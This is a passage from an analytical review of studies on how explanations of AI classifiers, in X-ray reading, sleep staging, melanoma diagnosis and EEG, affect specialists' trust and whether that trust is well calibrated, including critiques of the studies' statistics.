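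The researchers call the lower expectations underestimates because the classifier had been more accurate on the first 40 pictures. But if the highlights had been faithful, they would have exposed a shortcut, and some of this caution would have been sensible. The study had no real classifier, so nobody can say which estimates would have been right.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested how explanations of high faithfulness, explanations of low faithfulness and no explanation affected users' trust in classifiers of different accuracy. Adding an explanation lowered trust in the most accurate classifier. One suggested reason is that even the faithful explanations reflected statistical patterns where people expected human-like reasoning. Explanations made no difference for the least accurate classifier, because people distrusted it anyway. The study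 appeared four years before Han and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied faithfulness in connection with trust.

### When experts can see the mistakes

The results differ when experts can check the answers. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, analysed the responses of 111 people who reviewed an imaginary classifier of insects and other arthropods. About half had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs, of which the classifier labelled 19 correctly and 21 wrongly. An entomologist drew all the maps by highlighting the parts she would use to identify the animal, so the maps matched expert reasoning even when the labels were wrong.

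The researchers varied only the order of the labels, showing one group all the correct ones first and another all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The order made no significant difference for novices, who trusted the classifier throughout and greatly overestimated its accuracy. Experts who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the mistakes appeared, and 21 of these 28 people described such a fall afterwards. Among experts who saw the mistakes first, trust started low and mostly stayed low, even though all the later labels were correct. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust had risen, while 11 said they did not trust the system at all.

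Experts evidently still distrusted a classifier with a matching map when they could see its mistakes. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study had no mistakes to judge by, only the statement that every model was 97% accurate. Experts who judge a drowsiness detector will often be in a similar position, because the right answer may depend on a reaction time or a video they don't have. They know more about EEG than the novices knew about insects, but may be no better at spotting a wrong classification.

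Some evidence from language models fits this. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants how familiar they were with each question. Those who knew the answer were most accurate when they saw the model's solution without an explanation. Those who were unsure whether they could solve the problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with one kind of short explanation.

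Participants in the insect study tended to consult the explanation when they noticed an error, but not necessarily when the label looked right. Experts who did the same with a drowsiness detector would not notice when it gave correct verdicts for bad reasons, which is another argument for hiding the verdicts while they judge the maps. A team should also mix correct and wrong cases from the start, because two panels that see the same cases in a different order may reach different conclusions about the same detector.

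### Experts who agree on little

Specialists with similar knowledge sometimes react differently to a surprise. For *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) interviewed four people from agriculture and food research who had experience with predictive modelling. The participants explored food price forecasts in eight steps, which added the forecast's uncertainty, the model's fit to past prices, and then a second country. At each step, they answered four questions that gave a trust score from 0 to 24.

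Two of the four had high trust throughout and two had low trust. Their expectations of the forecast were the most prominent theme in the interviews. One participant trusted a forecast of rising prices because prices usually rise, while another distrusted it because the rise was too steep. When the forecasts for two countries diverged, two people's trust fell sharply. A third remained convinced, suggesting that particular events in one country might explain the difference.

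The forecasts came from a simple curve, a third-degree polynomial, which the researchers had fitted to past prices and extended five years ahead for illustration. The interviews show that a plausible curve can earn an experienced modeller's trust without any evidence that it forecasts well. They also show how an expert can defend a model by explaining away a mismatch. But there were only four people, and all of them saw the same steps in the same order, so the interviews can't show how often such trust arises or isolate its cause.

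### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) proposes that relevance maps encourage a version of it, in which people judge an explanation by whether it matches the one they expected. While preparing maps for a study of question-answering, the researchers caught themselves considering a map good when it highlighted the words they would have highlighted.

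Most experiments on the subject instead vary whether the model's verdict agrees with the expert's own. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from it. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, found the same preference among Dutch police officers and no effect of explanations on their trust.

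Preferring advice that agrees with one's own judgement can be reasonable. The invented technician from the previous section is right 70% of the time and works with a detector that is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 62 of every 100 recordings, and 56 of those shared answers (90%) will be right. On the other 38 recordings, the detector will be right 24 times (63%). She should therefore trust it more when it agrees with her, though she would still be right more often if she followed it when it disagrees.

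Agreement is weaker evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong on 15 of the 100 recordings instead of 6, they agree on 80 and are right on 65 of those. That is 81%, hardly better than the detector's usual 80%, so its agreement should reassure her very little. Shared mistakes are likely if the detector learned from labels written by specialists like her, or if its makers designed it around the bands she expects.

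In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for such shared errors among 28 trained pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a working AI model. The further the model's estimate was from a participant's first estimate, the further the participant's final estimate was from the model's. As the researchers recognised, this pattern alone doesn't prove bias, because a person who always moved 40% of the way towards the model's estimate would also produce it.

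They therefore estimated how much weight people gave to each source, using cases in which both the first and final estimates were more than five percentage points off. The model had more influence when its error was similar to the person's. When it was within 15 points of the first estimate and erred in the same direction, its weight was 0.60 and that of the person's own estimate was 0.25. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

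The researchers kept only the close cases in which the final answer erred in the same direction as the model, but they did not apply this filter to the distant cases. This weakens the comparison because it favours close cases in which people followed the model. It is also hard to separate the influence of the two estimates when they are close together. Still, an error that two sources share is hard to notice, however much weight people give to each.

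Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Wysocki and colleagues that is closer to the case of relevance maps. Participants who were deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 used a model's explanations to justify their initial decision, but kept it when the explanations contradicted it. If EEG specialists behave the same way, matching maps will make them more confident in a detector, while mismatching maps will seldom change their minds. The doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment were more even-handed. They gave X-ray classifiers higher average ratings than the students did when the map matched and lower ones when it didn't, but they were judging unfamiliar models and had no earlier verdict to defend.

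### When the model's answers are sometimes wrong

Experiments can test calibration if some of the model's answers are wrong and the researchers know which. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, published by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues in February 2026, describes such an experiment. Online, 218 people rated the suitability of six job applicants using each applicant's CV and a score from an AI system. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also received explanations of the scores.

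People trusted the accurate scores more and followed them more closely, so they noticed at least some of the errors. Explanations made little difference when the score was accurate, but when it was wrong, people who saw explanations followed it more closely than people who didn't. The explanations therefore made people's reliance on the scores less well calibrated, although the researchers had expected them to expose the errors.

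Hunsicker and colleagues also asked participants how far each score violated their expectations. In their analysis, these violations accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. This result is weaker evidence about cause than the rest of the study, because the researchers varied accuracy but only measured the violations. They had also preregistered a different explanation and adopted this one while writing the paper.

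An earlier experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), found no sign that explaining single predictions improved trust calibration. The model was right 75% of the time, and people on their own were right 63% of the time. In both experiments, everyone who received explanations got the same kind, and neither experiment tested whether a closer match with expert knowledge made a difference.

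### From invented maps to real detectors

Han and colleagues controlled the maps and described every model as equally accurate, so their results are good evidence that a match can cause experts to trust a model more than a mismatch does. A survey of real models would show this less clearly, because models with matching maps may also be more accurate or come from better-known laboratories, and experts might be responding to those differences.

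The same control prevents the experiment from showing whether the trust is deserved. In the experiment, a matching map was just as likely to be unfaithful as faithful, and whether a map matched was unrelated to the quality of the model. Among real detectors, matching and quality may be related. Suppose specialists expect a detector to get 75 verdicts in 100 right if its map matches and 60 if it doesn't, and never ask whether the map is faithful. If detectors with matching maps really do get 75 right and the others 60, the specialists' trust is well calibrated. If both kinds get 67 right, the specialists overrate detectors with matching maps by 8 and underrate the others by 7. The specialists behave the same way in both cases, so no experiment with invented models can distinguish them.

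Hand-drawn maps are also unusually clear. The highlights fell either on the lung or well away from it, whereas a real drowsiness detector may have 55% of its relevance in theta and alpha and the rest spread over other bands. Experts may react less strongly to such a map, or they may see in it what they hoped to find. The doctors also only had to recognise the right part of an X-ray, while EEG specialists have to decide whether more alpha should count towards drowsiness or against it.

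The results are also harder to interpret if the detector behaves as people expect. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that people can predict such a model's decisions more easily because the decisions seem to reflect beliefs they share. Researchers may then credit the explanation with an understanding that participants already had, so a fair test needs some models that behave in unexpected ways.

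A drowsiness team could run a better experiment with real detectors. It could train ten sound detectors and ten that rely on planted shortcuts, then measure the accuracy of all twenty on new drivers. Half of the specialists would see each detector's own table of band relevance, and the other half would see the same tables shuffled among the detectors. Every specialist would estimate how many of 100 verdicts on new drivers each detector will get right. If the estimates are more accurate with the real tables, the tables help specialists calibrate their trust. If the errors are equally large in both groups, and both groups give higher estimates whenever a table matches their expectations, a match raises specialists' trust without helping them judge a detector's accuracy.

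## Studies of specialists using explained models

The doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment judged classifiers that did not exist, so nobody could tell whether their trust was deserved. Other researchers have given specialists working models and compared their decisions with and without explanations. Some also recorded what the specialists did when the model's advice was wrong, which helps to show whether explanations improved their reliance on the model or only increased it.

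### What sleep technicians asked for

Sleep technicians label each 30 seconds of an overnight recording as wakefulness or a stage of sleep. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, interviewed ten technicians before designing a program to help them. Eight had used automatic scoring but preferred not to consult it, and they deleted the program's stages and scored the whole night themselves. Five of the ten named a lack of explanation as the main barrier besides inaccuracy. Eight wanted explanations tied to the EEG patterns in the scoring manual, and one wanted to check that a program used features such as sleep spindles and the size of alpha waves.

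One sample interview question was in which context explanations "are desired", which assumes that they are. The complaint about existing programs is more convincing because the researchers asked an open-ended question about what was wrong with them.

The technicians wanted to know whether a model finds the right patterns and whether it uses them. The finished program shows the first much better than the second. It uses a convolutional network that reads one EEG channel. The researchers reviewed the trained network's filters with one technician and edited them to look more like textbook patterns, for example by removing fast frequencies from the delta filters. The program draws a box wherever an edited filter responds strongly to a spindle or a K-complex. It marks delta waves as blocks that a technician can count, because the manual defines deep sleep as a 30-second window in which they fill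 more than 20% of the time. It also plots the strength of alpha, which weakens between wakefulness and N1.

A box shows that something like a spindle is present and that a filter responded to it, but later layers might not use that response. The program also highlights stretches of EEG with a large gradient, which comes closer to showing what the output depends on. But these highlights are saliency maps, and in the Houston simulations saliency maps looked much the same after the researchers had scrambled the network.

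The program also shows only the patterns that belong to the predicted stage, so it leaves out evidence against the prediction. If the network predicts N2, the technician sees boxes around spindles and K-complexes but no delta blocks, even if delta waves fill a third of the stretch and the right answer is deep sleep. The display is limited in this way because technicians usually spend five to ten seconds, and sometimes only one, on a stretch, and earlier versions that showed everything were hard to read.

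### The test with nine technicians

Hwang and colleagues then tested the program with the nine technicians who had not helped to design it. Four of them had less than five years' experience. The researchers used both 15-minute segments and isolated 30-second stretches of recordings from people with signs of sleep disorders. Each technician scored every recording twice, once with the full program and once either with the AI's predictions alone or with no AI. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the sleep stages so that a rare stage counts as much as a common one.

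| Technicians and recordings | Compared with | Score in the comparison | Score with AI and explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, all recordings | AI alone | 60.22 | 61.31 | 0.09 |
| Four less experienced, all recordings | AI alone | 56.75 | 60.59 | 0.05 |
| All nine, isolated stretches | AI alone | 46.55 | 50.28 | 0.03 |
| All nine, all recordings | No AI | 43.23 | 68.04 | 0.004 |

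Most of the benefit probably came from the AI's predictions. Adding explanations to them raised the average by about one point, whereas the full program beat unaided scoring by almost 25. (The two comparisons used different recordings, so one can't simply subtract one gain from the other.)

The paper gives no separate score for the five senior technicians. If all nine technicians counted equally in the averages, the seniors' estimated score fell from about 63.0 without explanations to 61.9 with them. A drop this small could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that explanations helped them.

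The gain among the less experienced is also uncertain, partly because there were only four of them. The p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement, and a two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.10. The paper's discussion gives 0.02 for the less experienced group and about 0.17 for everyone, which differ from the figures in its results section.

The results for wrong predictions matter more for calibration. The network was wrong on 121 of the 392 stretches. Technicians changed 28.5% of its wrong predictions both with and without explanations. They changed 15.7% to the correct stage without explanations and 16.4% with them, which is practically no difference.

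The paper's results for the four less experienced technicians are inconsistent. Their reported average rate of correct changes rose from 12.9% to 16.7%, but the test for improvement gave a p-value of 0.97. The test statistic is the one that arises when all four people change in the same direction, and the high p-value implies that they all got worse. Either the averages or the test result must be wrong.

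If explanations did not help technicians correct wrong verdicts, any real gain in their scores probably came from overruling fewer correct ones. This is a benefit, since people who overrule a good model lose accuracy, but it does not protect against the model's errors. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the explanations made predictions more convincing but failed to reveal doubtful ones. This may be partly because the display showed only evidence that supported each verdict.

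Agreement between technicians, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.35 without AI to 0.77 with the full program. Part of this increase must come from technicians accepting the same predictions, including wrong ones. So higher agreement among people who used the same model is weak evidence that they are right.

### How the explanations affected technicians' trust

Seven of the nine technicians told Hwang and colleagues that the program helped. When they agreed with a prediction and the program had marked the regions they would have chosen, they moved on with confidence. When they disagreed, the explanation often made the AI seem more reasonable. One technician said they might have concluded that the AI was inaccurate without explanations, but they had found convincing elements and gone back to the recording. Even a technician who did not find the program helpful came to see it as somewhat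 reasonable.

Explanations thus seem to have raised trust in both situations. In the second, the added trust may be deserved if the technician rechecks the recording and finds a real mistake. But correction rates did not change, which suggests that rechecking did little to help technicians tell the network's errors from their own.

The two technicians who found the program unhelpful were both senior. One thought it marked far too many delta waves, and the other worked too fast to look at anything except the EEG.

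Some technicians did learn something specific. Several found that they could tell REM sleep from N1 by sawtooth waves, a pattern they normally disregarded in favour of eye movements. Another noticed that the AI mistook sweat artefacts for delta waves, and from then on checked the marked regions whenever it predicted deep sleep. This is calibrated trust, and sweat artefacts could also mislead a drowsiness detector. The technician spotted the problem by seeing the explanations fail repeatedly, an opportunity that a panel approving a dozen good-looking maps does not have.

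### Wrong advice without explanations

Knowing how readily specialists follow unexplained wrong advice helps in judging what explanations add. In *World of ScoreCraft*, Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025) had 16 sleep technologists score one hour of sleep, recorded simultaneously with standard laboratory equipment and with a simpler set that patients attach themselves. Most of the technologists had never scored the self-applied kind of recording. Each technologist scored both recordings twice, at least a week apart, and in one round saw a recommended sleep stage for half of the 30-second stretches.

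One human scorer made all the recommendations, but the researchers labelled half of them as AI, with a robot symbol, and half as human, with a picture of a scientist. They replaced a fifth of the recommendations with errors that scorers typically make. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of the 16 participants when they scored the standard recording without advice.

| Recording | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
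|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | 85.4% | 90.8% | 82.1% |
| Self-applied equipment | 81.5% | 88.0% | 74.2% |

The technologists still gave the majority's answer on most stretches where the advice was wrong, so they did not follow it blindly. The drop was larger for the unfamiliar recording, which suggests that people rely more on advice when they are less sure how to read a signal. Overall, advice lowered accuracy on that recording from 81.5% to 78.3%. The high share of wrong recommendations for it, 42%, helps explain this.

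The table probably exaggerates how much correct advice helped and how much wrong advice hurt, because the stretches differ in difficulty. Even before the researchers added errors, the scorer who supplied the advice disagreed with the majority on 24% of stretches. By a rough calculation, these disagreements produced more than half of the wrong recommendations on the standard recording. Such stretches are hard to score with or without advice, while those with correct advice are easier than average. A better test would compare the same stretches with and without advice, counting only the deliberate errors.

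The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Holm and colleagues interpret this as willingness to accept AI assistance, but with 16 participants the estimate is imprecise. The odds of a correct answer were 1.2 times as high with the AI label (95% interval 0.8 to 1.9), so at a baseline of 91%, accuracy with that label could have been from 89% to 95%. The experiment also can't show how technologists respond to a real network's errors, which may be stranger than human ones and easier to notice.

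The technologists spent about two seconds on each stretch of EEG. An explanation that takes ten seconds to interpret would make this work several times slower, so many technologists would probably ignore it.

### A melanoma system that names its reasons

The fullest evidence on expert agreement comes from research on skin cancer. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers that used explainable AI to diagnose it, most with image-based explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) went further and compared a system's reasons with those of the dermatologists who used it.

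*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tries to avoid a weakness of ordinary relevance maps, which show which regions a network relied on but not which features it used there. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist sees a suspicious feature there, they will assume that the network used it. A blog post about the study, with the same title, calls this confirmation bias. Maps of EEG over time have the same weakness.

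Chanda and colleagues' system names features, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines where it found them. It predicts these features first and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two that point to melanoma. The named features therefore determine the diagnosis by design, whereas most relevance maps can't guarantee that the regions they highlight determined the output. The network could still detect "grey patterns" from some irrelevant property of the image.

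Fourteen dermatologists supplied the features and outlines for 3,611 images. The researchers used 2,646 of these for training and trained the network to minimise

loss = error in predicting the features + 10 × mismatch with the dermatologists' outlines,

where the mismatch compares the outlines with the network's own Grad-CAM map. This is the kind of penalty described in the section on expert checks, so part of the system's agreement with dermatologists is built in. The penalty had no measurable cost in accuracy. The system reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

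### How closely the reasons matched

Chanda and colleagues recruited 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, and had each diagnose about 15 images as melanoma or nevus (an ordinary mole). In the first phase, the clinicians worked alone, chose the features that supported their diagnosis and marked them on the image. In the second phase they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation. A major strength of the design is that the clinicians recorded their own reasons before seeing the system's, so they could not adjust them to fit.

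The measure of overlap between two lists of features was the Dice coefficient,

overlap = 2 × number of shared features / total number of features in both lists.

If a clinician names two features, the system names three and they share one, the overlap is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The average overlap between clinician and system was 0.27, which is low on a scale from 0 to 1, though the paper describes it as strong alignment. The result is still respectable because the system agreed with dermatologists about as well as they agreed with each other. Two clinicians looking at the same image had an average overlap of only 0.28.

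If specialists give such different reasons for diagnosing the same image, whether a system matches "the expert" can depend on which specialist is consulted rather than on how good the system is.

### Overlap and trust

The clinicians also rated their trust in each of the system's diagnoses from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues looked only at images where clinician and system had reached the same diagnosis, so that agreement about the diagnosis would not be confused with agreement about the reasons for it. Trust was slightly higher when the reasons overlapped more, with a rank correlation of 0.087 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15). The correlation was 0.23 for melanoma diagnoses and −0.10 for nevus diagnoses.

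Such a correlation could arise even if the explanations had no effect, because on easy images clinicians may both trust the system more and name the same obvious features as the system. To check for this, the researchers recalculated the correlation using trust ratings from the second phase, before the explanations appeared, and found a value of −0.05, which was not significant. This makes it more likely that seeing a matching explanation raised trust, at least for melanoma.

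But the effect was small. A correlation of 0.087 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the rankings, and 0.23 for about 5%. The hand-drawn maps of Han and colleagues affected doctors much more, but real explanations usually match only in part. The melanoma study also compared each explanation with the features the clinician had listed in an earlier phase, and a clinician may well accept a sensible feature that they had not listed.

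Chanda and colleagues attribute the negative result for nevi to one annotator's labels. The system's most common reason for calling something a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma, because one of the 14 annotators had chosen this label for most of the nevi. Many participants did not accept it as a reason. A drowsiness team that trains a network on a single specialist's annotations could likewise produce explanations that other specialists reject.

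### How much did trust rise?

The paper reports that explanations raised trust by 17.5%, but its average ratings rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95 on the ten-point scale, or 3.5%. The larger figure is presumably the average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (down 50%), the average change is a 25% rise, although the average rating is the same. The reported 12% rise in clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses is also only about 3.5% when calculated from the average ratings.

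Clinicians' trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.80 when they didn't. This difference was more than ten times as large as the one between seeing and not seeing explanations.

Clinicians' trust also did not vary with the system's stated confidence. In the third phase, the display included a confidence score that the researchers had adjusted to reflect how often the system was right. Average trust was 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain. Clinicians with well-calibrated trust would have trusted the uncertain diagnoses less.

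All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, so some of the rise in trust may have come from getting used to the system. A study that gave half of them the explanations first could separate this effect from that of the explanations.

### Following right and wrong diagnoses

The AI's diagnoses improved the clinicians' accuracy, but the explanations added little.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation |
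|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Agreement when the system was right (estimate) | – | about 80% | about 82% |

The change in accuracy from no AI to AI was clearly significant, but the change from AI to AI with explanations was not (p = 0.34). According to the blog post, the researchers were surprised because they had expected accuracy to rise along with trust.

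The last row of the table is not from the paper and assumes that the system was right on 81% of the images, as in its own test. With explanations, clinicians' agreement with the system rose by roughly two percentage points when it was right and by five when it was wrong. The second increase was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9 points), so it doesn't prove that explanations made clinicians more gullible. There is also no sign in these figures that explanations helped clinicians reject wrong diagnoses, which calibrated trust would require.

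Experience had a different effect in the melanoma study than in the sleep study. Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used it did best with the plain diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. This is possibly because the melanoma explanations used technical terms that only regular users know well, while the sleep program highlighted patterns every technician has learned to look for. The differences in both studies rest on small groups or weak correlations, so neither supports a general rule about who benefits.

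### The eye-tracking follow-up

In a second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version of the system with 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well, while a webcam or a dedicated eye tracker recorded where they looked. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% without the explanation to 82.7% with it (p = 0.013), a gain of about half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

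The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference from the first study. The new system was more accurate, scoring 86.5% on its internal test. It showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the old one listed every feature it detected. And the dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, without rating their trust or confidence. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell which mattered. The phases again came in a fixed order, so seeing the same images a second time may also have helped.

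The follow-up didn't measure trust, but its figures allow a rough check on reliance. With only two possible diagnoses, a dermatologist who stops agreeing with a wrong verdict becomes right, and one who starts agreeing with a wrong verdict becomes wrong. It follows that

change in accuracy = change in agreement with right verdicts − change in agreement with wrong verdicts,

where each change is a share of all cases. The total change in agreement is the sum of the same two quantities. In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists agreed with the system in 85.5% of cases without explanations and in 87.4% with them, a rise of 1.9 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8. Solving the two equations gives a rise of about 2.3 points in agreement with right verdicts and a fall of about 0.5 in agreement with wrong ones.

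That pattern is desirable, unlike in the first study, where agreement with wrong diagnoses rose. But the eye-tracking data cover only 753 of the 1,216 diagnoses used to calculate accuracy, and a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance. The calculation would be worth repeating on the complete data.

The dermatologists made more fixations (points where the gaze settles) when they disagreed with the system. With explanations, they averaged 22.7 fixations when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. Some of this difference may arise because people disagree more about difficult images, which take more looking anyway. If disagreement itself prompts the extra effort, dermatologists will scrutinize a wrong diagnosis less when they share it than when they reject it. When the system was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant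 difference in the number of fixations with and without explanations.

### What clinicians say they rely on

Some researchers use surveys and interviews to ask clinicians what would make them trust a model. *Human-Centered AI in Sleep Health Management* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of how people design, judge or use AI for sleep. Six of them concerned deep-learning models for diagnosis. These focused on technical ways to explain a model and included little testing in routine care.

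One study in the review, by Abdelaal and colleagues, found that clinicians' confidence depended mainly on scientific validation, regulatory approval and accuracy figures. The clinicians also wanted to know whether the data really came from the patient and how often the patient had worn the device. Their job differs from the technicians', which may explain why they put evidence of performance ahead of explanations while some technicians complained about unexplained predictions. A technician has to accept or change hundreds of individual predictions a night, and a model's average accuracy doesn't show which ones are wrong. The average is more useful to a clinician who is deciding whether to use a product at all.

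What people say they want may also differ from what influences them. In the melanoma study, which recorded trust for each diagnosis, the strongest influence on trust was whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis. Few people would list agreement as a requirement. Another study in the review provides some evidence from behaviour. Staff on hospital wards for older patients received under-mattress sensors that tracked sleep automatically, but preferred to keep their handwritten sleep logs until they had verified the sensors' accuracy.

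Dai and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies they included, so a finding's inclusion in their review is not evidence that it is strong. This matters for the sleep-staging test, where they report that explanations significantly improved accuracy and agreement among less experienced technicians. The agreement figures covered all nine technicians, and Dai and colleagues omit that explanations did not help the technicians catch more of the AI's errors.

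Specialists can learn from validation figures when to defer to a model, which is harder to learn from an explanation. For example, Wang, Yuan and Jing (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* that SCORE-AI, which separates normal from abnormal clinical EEGs, correctly classified 90% of normal recordings, compared with 73.3% for the consensus of three experts. It detected 86.7% of abnormal recordings, compared with 93.3% for the experts.

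If half of all recordings are abnormal and the errors of SCORE-AI and the experts are independent, SCORE-AI will be right about 66% of the time when it calls a recording normal and the experts call it abnormal, but only about 44% of the time when it calls a recording abnormal and they call it normal. The experts should usually defer to SCORE-AI in the first case but not in the second. These percentages would change if the share of abnormal recordings were different, or if SCORE-AI tended to repeat the mistakes of the experts whose labels it learned from.
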